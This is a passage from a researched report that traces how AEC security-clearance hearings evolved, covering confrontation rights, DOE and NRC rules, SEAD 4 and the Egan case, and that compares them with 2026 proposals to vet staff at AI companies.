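A person could now cross-examine anyone who had made an adverse statement, spoken or written, on a disputed issue. The AEC no longer left it to the board to decide whether a witness was worth calling. There were three exceptions:

1. The source was a confidential informant who had done intelligence work for the government, and the head of the department that supplied the information certified that naming the source would substantially harm the national interest.
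2. The source could not appear because of death, severe illness or something similar.
3. The source could not appear for some other reason that the AEC considered "good and sufficient".

When the AEC used an exception, it had to give the accused as detailed a summary of the statement as security allowed, and the board had to remember that nobody had cross-examined the source. Only the five commissioners, not the General Manager, could refuse clearance in such a case.

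The exception for intelligence work protected undercover agents, whose names the government had the best reason to conceal, but not a landlady or former colleague who simply preferred to remain anonymous.

The exception for "good and sufficient" reasons was much looser. An official might argue that a landlady was afraid to testify against her former tenant, or that an FBI agent had promised not to name her. The AEC would then judge whether its own excuse was acceptable. The main safeguard was that only the commissioners could refuse clearance in such a case. The five commissioners, all presidential appointees, were busy and unlikely to want many of these cases, so officials had a reason to produce the witness or drop the charge.

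If Hale had faced his three charges under these rules, his lawyer could have asked any former club member who named him as an officer what the officer looked like and when he had served. An honest answer might have led to Price. The government could still have kept an undercover agent's name secret, but only with a formal certificate, and Hale would have received a summary. That might not have helped him much, because a summary such as "A source reports that you were an officer in 1941" contains almost nothing that he could disprove.

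Other evidence also became easier to challenge. A board could accept documents and other physical evidence, except investigative reports, without a witness to vouch for them, and the accused could try to rebut them. The board could consider a secret document without showing it to the accused only if the AEC had found that the document appeared relevant and that leaving it out would substantially harm national security. In that case, the accused again received a summary.

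The AEC again changed the role of the government's lawyer. It now called him the Hearing Counsel, and he openly prepared the government's case, though he still had to bring out facts favourable to the accused and stay out of the board's deliberations. The new title described the role more honestly, since a lawyer who questions the accused on the government's behalf is not a neutral adviser. But the Hearing Counsel also decided whether to request a subpoena when the accused needed help in producing a witness, so Hale would have had to ask the opposing lawyer to help him make Price testify.

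| Rule | 1950 | 1956 | 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer the charges | 10 days | 20 days | 20 days |
| Notice of the hearing | 48 hours | One week | One week |
| Government's lawyer | None required | Lawyer for the board | Lawyer who prepared the AEC's case |
| Subpoenas for the accused's witnesses | No procedure | No procedure | If the government's lawyer asked for them |
| Questioning a secret source | Only if the FBI produced the source | The board could also ask to question the source in private | A right to cross-examine, with three exceptions |
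| Final refusal | General Manager | General Manager | General Manager, or the commissioners if nobody had cross-examined a source |

Two parts of the 1962 regulation worked against the accused. The commissioners could refuse a clearance in any case if they thought national security required it. The board had to find not only that clearance would not endanger the common defence and security, but also that it would be "clearly consistent with the national interest". Hale would have had a better chance of disproving a false charge under the 1962 regulation, though a true charge might have done him more harm.

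### Was the AEC the first agency to grant confrontation?

In 1960 the AEC gave contractors' workers a right to confront their accusers because Eisenhower ordered it to, so it did not lead other agencies by choice. The same order applied to the Defense Department, which cleared far more industrial workers. Wulf cites Brown's praise of the AEC as an example to other agencies, but that praise dates from 1958, before the AEC had granted the right to anyone.

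In 1962 the AEC also extended the same protection to its own employees, which Executive Order 10865 did not require because it covered industry, not the civil service. The AEC has a better claim to being first here. It may have been the first federal agency to protect its staff in this way, but confirming that would require checking every other agency's rules for its employees. Even if it was, the change affected a small part of the programme, because in 1956 contractors employed about 14 people for each person on the AEC's staff.

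### Did fewer people lose their clearances?

The rules are much easier to trace than their effects. Young's study describes the 1962 procedure in detail, but he deliberately left out statistics. John Waters, who had helped write the 1956 regulation, reviewed the chapter on the AEC, so the study is probably reliable on what the rules required. It cannot show whether boards followed them or whether more people won their cases.

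The best baseline for judging refusal rates after 1962 is the Santa Fe office's record for 1950 to 1953, when 18 of 46 decided cases ended in refusal. A lower rate would not prove that cross-examination had made the difference, because public fear of communism had declined, more people needed only an L clearance, and officials could settle doubtful cases in interviews. A higher rate would also be hard to interpret, because officials might have dropped weak cases and sent only strong ones to a board.

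The change probably had much of its effect before hearings began. An official who knew that a source would have to answer questions had a reason to check the source's story first. If the source refused to appear, the official might drop the charge, and no count of hearings would include the person who benefited.

The new right did little for people who had already lost their cases. In 1962, as in 1956, the AEC would reconsider a refusal if the person had new evidence or could prove that he had reformed. Hale had never been an officer of the club, so he could not show that he had reformed, and he could not easily find evidence against an informant whose name he still did not know.

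## Which parts of the system survive today?

The legal test of 1946, the Q clearance and much of the hearing procedure of 1962 are still in use. Congress abolished the AEC in January 1975, and two other agencies took over its clearance work. At the Department of Energy, which owns the weapons laboratories, a single judge now decides doubtful cases. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has kept a procedure much closer to the AEC's. Both agencies have replaced the AEC's criteria with government-wide guidelines.

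### The division of the AEC

Congress divided the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, largely because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The Energy Research and Development Administration ran the laboratories and weapons plants until the new Department of Energy absorbed it in October 1977.

The Department of Energy's clearance rules are now Part 710 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's are Part 10 of the same title. Both agencies still cite section 145 of the 1954 Act and Eisenhower's 1960 order on industrial secrets as authority. Before granting a clearance, an official at either agency must find that it will not endanger the common defence and security and is "clearly consistent with the national interest". Starting in 1962, the AEC's boards had to make the same two findings.

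The department's procedure now also covers people in "sensitive positions", jobs in which someone could seriously harm national security without seeing any classified information.

### An Energy Department case, from notice to appeal

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2026) sets out the department's steps as of July 2026. A doubtful case usually begins with a "consultation", the successor to the AEC's informal interview. If the consultation does not settle the matter, the local manager must confer with the department's director of personnel security before opening a formal case. The manager can suspend an employee's clearance in the meantime. The AEC reserved that power for its General Manager in 1956, but it has since returned to a local official.

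The manager then sends a notification letter, which must describe the derogatory information in as much detail as security permits and explain why it creates a doubt. Suppose Robert Hale, the invented metallurgist, receives his letter on 2 March 2026. He has until 22 March to ask for a hearing. If he misses this deadline without an extension, the manager decides the case from the file, but Hale can still appeal. If his request reaches the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals on 25 March, the hearing should begin by 24 May.

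Hale could do little about a late hearing, because the department calls its time limits "desired time frames" and states that missing them gives the person no rights.

The director of the Office of Hearings and Appeals appoints an administrative judge, a lawyer on the department's staff who holds a Q clearance. The judge still works for the agency that brought the charges, but the local manager no longer chooses who hears the case. The judge may not discuss the case privately with either side, except for scheduling and procedure, a rule that Roger Robb's week with the Oppenheimer board would have broken. The judge starts with the notification letter and Hale's response, whereas an AEC board read the investigative file before it met the accused.

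Hale can bring a lawyer at his own expense. The department's lawyer must help to bring out facts favourable to Hale as well as unfavourable ones. If a witness he needs is reluctant to testify, Hale can ask the judge for a subpoena, and the judge must grant such requests liberally. In 1962 he would have had to persuade the government's lawyer to request one.

All witnesses testify under oath or affirmation, and both sides can cross-examine them where possible. The three exceptions for absent sources have barely changed since 1962, and Hale would still receive a summary of any statement whose source he could not cross-examine. The judge can accept a statement about the character of an organisation without cross-examination. Hale might therefore be able to question the person who called him an officer of the political club, but not the expert who called the club subversive.

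In practice, Hale carries the burden of proof, because the judge must refuse clearance unless the evidence supports both required findings. The department also tells its officials to resolve "any doubt" in favour of national security, almost the same words the majority of the Oppenheimer board used in 1954. As a safeguard at the start of the process, the department must find a person eligible if the investigation produces no derogatory information.

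The judge has 30 days from receiving the transcript to issue a written decision, with a finding and reasons on every charge. The decision is binding unless someone appeals. This is the largest change from the AEC's procedure, in which boards only gave advice. Hale has 30 days to appeal, and the department's security officials can appeal against a decision in his favour.

A panel of three headquarters employees hears the appeal on the existing record. The department's deputy director for security chairs it, one member is a department lawyer, and only one of the three may come from the security field. The panel's decision is final within the department. If the judge relied on secret evidence or a source whom Hale could not question, the Secretary may make the final decision to refuse clearance, and cannot delegate that decision in a contractor employee's case.

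### Losing a clearance without a hearing

An employee can still lose a clearance without a hearing before a judge. If someone refuses to answer relevant questions or to take a required polygraph test, the department can withdraw the clearance administratively. The person can complain in writing to the director of personnel security, whose decision is final.

An employee who faces a serious criminal charge can continue with the clearance case, in which he must answer every question, or withdraw and lose the clearance at least until the criminal case ends. He might lose his job if he stays silent, but his answers might help the prosecutor.

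The employer can also end a case. If a contractor moves Hale to other work and no longer needs him to have a clearance, the department stops the proceedings without a decision. AEC officials described a similar practice in 1953, when employers withdrew requests for candidates who ran into difficulty. Hale would avoid a formal refusal but lose the chance to clear his name.

### The NRC's older procedure

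Most of the procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Restricted Data* (2026) resembles the AEC's procedure of the 1960s. One hearing examiner has replaced the board but still only makes a recommendation. A three-member panel can review the recommendation, and a senior NRC official makes the final decision. The accused has 72 hours to challenge the examiner and five days to ask for the panel, the same limits as in 1950. As before, the government's lawyer is called the Hearing Counsel, controls requests for subpoenas, and must avoid "the attitude of a prosecutor".

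In some respects the NRC gives the accused more protection than the Department of Energy does. It must supply the records behind the charges within 30 days of a request, except for classified material and anything that would reveal a confidential source. It has also dropped the AEC's loose exception for "good and sufficient" reasons, so the examiner can use an ordinary witness's untested statement only if the witness is dead, seriously ill or similarly unable to appear. An NRC employee also cannot serve as examiner in another NRC employee's case, a protection the AEC introduced in 1956.

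The NRC is stricter than the Energy Department about written answers. The accused must respond to each allegation separately, and the NRC treats silence on any of them as an admission. The Energy Department treats a request for a hearing, even without a written answer, as a denial of every allegation.

The two agencies also differ on whether to consider what the programme would lose without a person. Neither the department's judge nor the NRC's examiner may consider this, but the NRC official who makes the final decision must. The department doesn't require anyone to do so. Of the two agencies, therefore, only the NRC retains in its rules the reasoning that helped Edward Condon in 1948.

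### From the AEC's criteria to national guidelines

The Energy Department's 1994 regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter*, still contained the department's own criteria. In October 2016 the department dropped "Criteria" from the title and adopted the government-wide guidelines of December 2005, which are an appendix in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). It now uses their successor, Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in December 2016. SEAD 4 has 13 guidelines, each listing facts that raise concern and facts that can outweigh them.

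| AEC concern in 1950 | Position under SEAD 4 |
|---|---|
| Espionage, sabotage, support for revolution by force | Still a concern |
| Close relatives in a hostile country | Still a concern, and wider: it includes other foreign contacts, property and business interests |
| False or missing answers on the questionnaire | Still a concern |
| Breaches of security rules | Still a concern, with a separate guideline on misuse of computers |
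| Heavy drinking, drugs and crime | Still a concern, and one incident can be enough to raise it |
| Serious mental disorder | Still a concern, but not merely because someone has sought counselling |
| Sympathy with subversive "lines", or membership of a front organisation | No equivalent unless the group supports violence or other illegal means |
| Homosexuality | No longer a concern in itself; the guideline covers criminal or compulsive sexual behaviour and the risk of blackmail |
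| Conscientious objection | No equivalent |
| Debt | Absent from the AEC's list; now a guideline of its own |

An official today would judge Hale's file very differently. His wife's visits to her communist brother would probably not matter unless the brother had foreign ties or supported violence. The omission from the questionnaire would still be serious. His fine for drunken driving fell into neither category in 1950 but would now raise a concern about alcohol, although a single offence from five years earlier might be easy to explain.

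The NRC kept its own list for longer, and its 13 criteria of 1982 were still in force in August 2026, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for Determining Eligibility for Access to Restricted Data* (2026). They included advocating, even in private, "actions that may be inimical to the interest of the United States", which could cover opposition to a weapons programme.

On 11 August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Modernization* (2026) replaced the published list of criteria with a reference to SEAD 4, to take effect on 26 October unless the agency received significant objections. The agency explained that its internal directive already applied SEAD 4. Until the change, therefore, anyone who looked up the published criteria found a list that officials no longer relied on. The amendment kept a clause that lets the NRC treat facts outside its criteria as derogatory,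 as the AEC had also allowed itself to do in 1950.

### *Egan* and the courts

A person who loses the final appeal has little chance of persuading a court that the agency was wrong. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, which the Supreme Court decided in February 1988. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base in Bremerton, Washington. The Navy denied him a clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier convictions he had not disclosed, and past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because his job required one.

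Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Court held, by five votes to three, that the board could not examine whether the Navy had been right to refuse the clearance. The board could check only whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused it, and whether a transfer to a less sensitive job was feasible. The majority wrote that "no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". It reasoned that a refusal is a prediction about future behaviour, that the President is responsible for protecting secrets, and that outsiders are poorly placed to judge how much risk is acceptable. The dissenters thought Congress had entitled employees like Egan to a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

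The majority in *Egan* left Congress free to provide for more review. The case also concerned a board's powers under a statute and involved no claim that an agency had violated the Constitution. Four months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring constitutional claims, and lower courts have disagreed about how far that ruling applies in clearance cases. They have been more willing to check whether an agency followed its own rules. If the department refused to let Hale question a witness, a court might order a new hearing, but it would be very unlikely to decide for itself whether he was a risk.

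*Egan* therefore makes the agencies' written procedures more important, because they are most of what a court can enforce. The department's disclaimer about time limits matters for the same reason, since a court cannot enforce a deadline that gives the accused no rights.

### Revocations ordered by the President

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke any clearances held by John Bolton, a former national security adviser, and about 50 former intelligence officials who had signed a public letter during the 2020 election campaign. In a memorandum of 22 March he named more people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. He did not first give any of them a statement of charges or a hearing. President Eisenhower had also cut off Oppenheimer's access before any hearing, but the AEC then charged Oppenheimer and heard his case.

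Zaid sued, and in December 2025 Amir Ali, a federal judge in Washington, temporarily barred the government from applying the memorandum to Zaid. *Egan* was the main obstacle to his suit. He overcame it because he challenged the use of revocation as punishment, without individual assessment, rather than an official's judgment of risk. Ali left the government free to review Zaid's clearance through the ordinary procedure.

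The atomic agencies' rules allow similar action. The Energy Department's procedure does not limit the Secretary's power to revoke access. The NRC's commissioners can set their procedure aside if they decide that using it would be inconsistent with national security, and that decision is conclusive.

An order of April 2025 required the Department of Energy to attach expiry dates to many regulations issued under the Atomic Energy Act and other energy laws. *Zero Based Regulating* (2026), the department's response, lists the parts that will lapse unless the Secretary extends them. Part 710, which contains the department's own hearing rules, is not on the list, probably because the department left out rules that Congress requires or that it needs for its legal duties. Part 725, which governs the access permits that companies have used since the 1950s, will expire five years after the 2026 rule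 takes effect unless the Secretary extends it.

### Current cases

The Office of Hearings and Appeals publishes its decisions with the names removed, so outsiders can read the kind of reasoning that the AEC kept private. The case numbers also give a rough idea of the workload. Weinstock (2025), in *Personnel Security Hearing*, decided case 118 of the 2025 series, filed on 13 May. Case 205, also before Weinstock, dates from 11 September. If the office numbers cases in the order they arrive, it received 87 cases in 121 days, or about 260 a year.

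The AEC held about 400 hearings between the spring of 1948 and March 1953, or roughly 80 a year. The department may therefore receive about three times as many requests a year as the AEC held hearings, though some people presumably withdraw before their hearings. Weinstock decided the two cases 132 and 83 days after filing. Judging by the Santa Fe figures, cases took about five months in the early 1950s, but two cases are too few to prove that the process is now faster.

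Outcomes are available for part of one week. The Department of Energy's *Summary of Decisions* (2025) for 8 to 12 December includes these three:

| Date | Concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December | Money | Refused |
| 11 December | Alcohol and criminal conduct | Granted |
| 12 December | Sexual behaviour and criminal conduct | Refused |

Three cases are too few to establish a refusal rate, but they concern very different subjects from the cases Adam Yarmolinsky collected in 1955, most of which were about communism.

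Investigation takes time before any of this begins. *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (ClearanceJobs, 2025) reports that in the first half of fiscal 2025 the department took longer to process Top Secret clearances than Secret ones, and took longest to reinvestigate people who already had a clearance.

### The rules of 1950, 1962 and 2026

| | AEC, 1950 | AEC, 1962 | Energy Department, 2026 |
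|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Written charges; 10 days to answer | Written charges; 20 days to answer | Written charges with an explanation of the doubt; 20 days to request a hearing |
| Who hears the case | Three-member board, which recommends | Three-member board, which recommends | One administrative judge, who decides |
| Evidence | Secret FBI reports; no right to question sources | Right to cross-examine, with three exceptions | Nearly the same right and exceptions; subpoenas from the judge |
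| Counsel | Own lawyer; no government lawyer required | Own lawyer; government lawyer prepares the case | Own lawyer, at own expense; government lawyer represents the department |
| Final decision or appeal | Advice from the Review Board; decision by the General Manager | Decision by the General Manager, or by the commissioners if a source escaped cross-examination | Appeal by either side to a three-member panel; the Secretary may decide cases with untested or secret evidence |

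## What would clearances for AI laboratory staff take from the AEC system?

On 6 December 2026 Reuters reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies. Such a rule would revive the AEC's central practice of having the government decide which private employees could do certain work. But Congress had given the AEC a legal test and a defined category of secret data, and the AEC held hearings for people it had doubts about. No statute, definition or hearing procedure for the NSA's rule had become public by 8 December, when the agency responded to the report.

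### The NSA's plan for cryptography research

Encryption protects messages and bank transfers with mathematical problems that nobody can solve quickly. If an AI model finds a shortcut, anyone who has that shortcut may be able to read the protected traffic. On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that at least one important cryptographic protocol was weaker than experts had believed. According to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), Axios then reported that AI companies had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

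Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carries the Reuters report, in which two anonymous sources said the NSA might require US clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA might also demand to see any significant code-breaking result first. The sources said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November.

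The NSA had shown its proposed rules to the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how the government would impose them, which agency would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. Reuters also noted that the government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive government work, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The AEC's control of atomic data, which covered a university physicist's calculations, was one such case.

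Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make the decisions about code-breaking research. But Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts thought controls on research would harm national security.

In a statement on 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was helping AI companies resist foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The statement therefore left the clearance plan about as uncertain as before.

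### The offer of help with vetting

Six months earlier, President Trump had offered AI companies help with vetting their staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The partnerships were meant to protect the most advanced American AI from theft, including distillation, in which a rival trains a copy on a model's answers. The agencies could give several kinds of help, including "assisting with personnel vetting".

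The President did not name any jobs or require any company to accept federal help with vetting. He also stated that the memorandum created no rights enforceable against the government, so a researcher who lost a job after federal officials helped to vet her could not rely on it in court.

A week later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two best models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its foreign employees lost access too, though nobody had accused any of them of wrongdoing. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June.

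### Khawam and Schnabel's graded vetting

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026), Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed a way to avoid such blanket bans. They started from the US "deemed export" rule, under which a company that shows controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's country. Defence contractors and chip makers have long dealt with the rule through technology control plans, which set out who may see what and under which conditions. Khawam and Schnabel wanted every leading AI company with foreign staff near controlled technology to have such a plan.

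They would match the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do:

| Access | Proposed vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, which covers most staff | A check of legal status and a search of government lists |
| Querying unreleased models, or testing models for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities | A review of the person's contacts with certain countries |
| Moving a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or disabling its safeguards | More rigorous scrutiny |

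For the most sensitive jobs, a company could add a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and factors from SEAD 4, the guidelines federal agencies now use for clearances.

Under this plan, nationality alone would not disqualify anyone. The review would look at regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other signs that a person might pass technology on. Some foreign researchers would still need a government licence. Each application covers one person, and the company must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Existing exemptions help nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exemption covers Chinese nationals. Government policy is to refuse Chinese nationals any licence for technical data on weapons.

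Zhang Min, a hypothetical researcher, is a Chinese citizen who works at a California AI company and phones her parents in Nanjing every week. She wants to test whether an unreleased model could help someone make a chemical weapon. A reviewer would probably note the calls because her parents are Chinese nationals, but the company could decide they were harmless. If the test might reveal ordinary controlled technology, she would have to wait for a licence. If it might reveal weapons data, the company would probably keep her off the test and let her use the model for other work.

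Zhang would have had a harder time at the AEC, which from 1949 considered foreign citizens only for essential jobs that no available American could do as well.

### Earlier proposals and the September accord

Concern about security at AI companies predates all these plans. The Washington Times (2024) reported that an inquiry by Gladstone AI, a firm working with the State Department, found minimal security and people running experiments on laptops without proper supervision. A War on the Rocks article (2025) by a frequent critic of government secrecy argued that transparency was not enough to stop China from stealing or sabotaging American work.

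Several proposals in 2025 dealt with staff more directly:

- IFP (2025), a policy institute, asked the government to help the builders, operators and users of advanced AI data centres with personnel screening, among other things.
- Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, made personnel security one part of a national programme to protect AI systems from the most capable attackers.
- ClearanceJobs went furthest. It imagined a government programme in which cleared engineers built AI in a highly secure environment and guarded model weights like weapons designs.

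Only the last of these described anything like the AEC's workforce, and it was a hypothetical example.

In 2026, before the June executive order on AI, some administration officials also suggested barring foreign employees from the most advanced models. They dropped the idea after companies objected, according to a report in The Information that Khawam and Schnabel cite. In November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that the federal government should take responsibility for the companies' security instead of leaving it to them as a business decision.

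The White House accord of 29 September 2026 took the opposite approach, with voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. The reported terms do not include vetting or clearing staff, although a company could choose to treat vetting as an internal control.

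### Comparisons that others have drawn

The most direct link to the atomic system is an amendment to the defence bill that Representative Harrigan of North Carolina proposed in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would have the Pentagon identify AI systems that would pose a grave threat if an adversary stole them. In planning how to limit their spread, the Pentagon would consider borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of Restricted Data. It would also assess a centralised, highly secure government project to build such systems. The amendment does not propose clearances for company staff, but clearance is a basic part of the Restricted Data rules that the Pentagon would study.

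RAND, a research organisation, looked for lessons in the security rules of the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. The bodies that wrote them believed market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. The rules use rewards and penalties to change how firms weigh the costs and benefits of security.

In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith stressed that much of the most sensitive technology now belongs to private companies, whereas during the Cold War much of it was inside government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small defence industry. This contrast only partly fits the AEC, because contractors employed most of the people it cleared.

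### The AEC and the AI plans on six points

Khawam and Schnabel based their model on export controls and never mention the AEC. The comparisons in the table and the rest of this part are therefore inferences from the AEC's rules, not claims by the people who proposed the AI plans.

| | AEC | NSA's reported plan | Khawam and Schnabel's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954 | Undecided | Export regulations, and the company's own powers as an employer |
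| Information protected | Restricted Data | "Sensitive" AI cryptography work, with no public definition | Controlled technology, and the models, weights and code that might reveal it |
| Who investigates | The FBI, joined by the Civil Service Commission in 1952 | Presumably a federal agency, since the clearances would be government ones | The company, possibly with federal help |
| What counts against a person | Published criteria on politics, associations and character | Unknown; SEAD 4 would apply to an ordinary clearance | Ties to certain countries, with SEAD 4 factors for the most sensitive jobs |
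| Hearing | Yes, with a right to cross-examine most sources from 1962 | Unknown | None proposed |
| Final decision | General Manager, or the commissioners in some cases | Unknown | The company, or the government if the job needs a licence |

#### Legal basis

The AEC's power over private employees came from a statute, which the agency applied largely through contracts. The NSA could put clearance terms into its own contracts with AI companies, but those terms would not cover research that Google pays for itself. A rule for privately funded work would need separate authority. If the NSA relied on secret accusers, a cryptographer who lost a job could use the argument that succeeded in *Greene v. McElroy*, that neither the President nor Congress had explicitly approved the practice.

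Khawam and Schnabel's plan is easier to start because export regulations already exist. But the deemed-export rule covers only foreign persons. An American engineer with large gambling debts needs no export licence to see the same weights, so a company that vetted him would be acting on its own initiative. The June memorandum would not fill this gap, because it offers only voluntary help.

#### The information protected

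Congress told the AEC which data were secret. The label "sensitive cryptography work" is much harder to apply. It might cover only attacks on encryption in current use, or also a proof about a mathematical problem that could someday lead to an attack. A researcher needs to know which meaning applies before starting work.

One of Reuters' sources warned that some foreign cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The same could happen to a private scientist who produced Restricted Data.

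An employee can ask an AI model a question and receive controlled information that nobody had written down before, a problem the AEC did not have with its paper files. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want companies to log people's questions to internal models and the answers, because a record of who opened which file would not include these exchanges.

#### Who investigates, and what they look for

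If companies do the vetting, rejected applicants may never learn the reason. This happened under the AEC when Holmes & Narver rejected applicants after its own checks.

Khawam and Schnabel's main test is narrower than the AEC's criteria, which covered lawful political opinions and a spouse's friends. But it could be harsher on people with family abroad. In 1950 the AEC counted a close relative in a hostile country against a person only if the person's own views were sympathetic to subversive "lines". Under their test, Zhang's weekly calls to her parents could count as continuing contact whatever she thinks of the Chinese government.

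#### Hearings and final decisions

California law already gives employees some protection. An employer that pays an outside firm for an investigative report on someone must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written consent and let them request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a candidate a counterintelligence assessment.

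Khawam and Schnabel suggest two ways around the problem. Federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's procedures for certain AI jobs. Either would help protect sources, but a researcher might lose her job because of a recommendation that neither she nor her employer could examine. In 1950 the AEC at least sent people written charges and let them reply, even when it withheld the informant's name.

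The company would formally make the decision, but it would have little reason to reject a federal warning. If it ignored one and the employee turned out to be a spy, its executives would have to explain why they had ignored it. An official whom the employee could not identify might therefore, in effect, decide the case.

A company or agency could avoid much of this by giving the person a summary of the concern and a chance to respond to someone who did not make the original recommendation. The AEC's 1962 rules show that the government can do this and still protect an undercover source. If the NSA used the ordinary clearance system for industry, Eisenhower's 1960 order would probably give researchers similar procedural protections.

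### The case for clearances

Foreign governments have good reasons to spy on AI companies, and there is recent evidence that people are trying. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes the arrest of an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia. The Justice Department announced on 13 October that it had charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters reported that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. No court has yet tested these allegations.

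The same report describes years of warnings by OpenAI staff. Five people said anyone with access to the company's code could see technical details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI replied that it kept much of its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls. According to one source, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August.

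Anthropic said in its stock market filing that people had sought jobs there "under false identities" and that it expected more attempts (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It also warned that states or competitors might put pressure on employees after they joined. Lohn (2026) testified to a congressional commission on China that the Chinese authorities had tempted some AI researchers through talent programmes and coerced others.

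The companies have begun to respond. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets staff strictly and monitors insider risks, and it has hired people from US intelligence for this work. But a company cannot search FBI or intelligence files on its own, and it may put speed ahead of security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

This evidence supports some kinds of vetting better than others. A basic identity check with fingerprints could catch many false applicants at little cost. Continuous vetting would be more useful than a full investigation at hiring for an employee whom a foreign government approaches two years later. The NSA's clearances would cover only cryptography, and nothing in the Saudi case suggests that the engineer worked on it. Better limits on who can see which code would reduce the damage from any spy,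 cleared or not. The AEC combined clearances with such limits under its "need to know" rule.

### The case against

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. This is a strong objection to permanent secrecy, but a weaker one if the NSA wants only a few months to replace a broken protocol before criminals learn how to attack it. However, the NSA's job also includes breaking codes, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a weakness and use it. If the agency saw every discovery first and controlled who else could see it, someone outside would need to check that it was getting the flaws fixed.

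Companies could also lose many of their researchers if staff needed clearances. Khawam and Schnabel cite an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That figure overstates the share a citizenship rule would exclude, because it includes naturalised Americans and Americans with foreign degrees. Even so, in *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*, Kraus (2025) credits foreign-born researchers with America's lead in AI. Reuters expected that companies would have to seek exemptions for foreign experts or reserve key research for American staff. The AEC could treat foreign scientists as rare exceptions because most of its workforce was American. An AI company that copied this policy might have to argue that a large part of its research team was irreplaceable.

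Driving researchers away could also help China, the country the rules are meant to keep out. Lohn told the commission that American policies that repelled foreign talent had helped China recruit. A Chinese researcher whom an American company turns away may take her skills to a competitor in Beijing, which would benefit even if she stole nothing.

Delay is the other major drawback. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Q clearances for Holmes & Narver's workers before the 1954 tests took 102 days on average. If a new cryptographer's clearance took that long, the wait would exceed the estimated American lead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) found that current hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring outside AI experts into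 government quickly enough for a crisis. Clearing staff at several large companies would add to the demand on the same system.

The government could reduce the delay by letting current staff keep working while it investigated them, as Congress did for the Manhattan Project's workers in 1946. But some people it later refused would already have seen the secrets. Khawam and Schnabel's tiers would also limit the delay, because most employees would need only a quick check. Tiers are the better choice for general AI research, where few people can move the weights. They would help a cryptography team less, because the NSA might consider every member's work sensitive.
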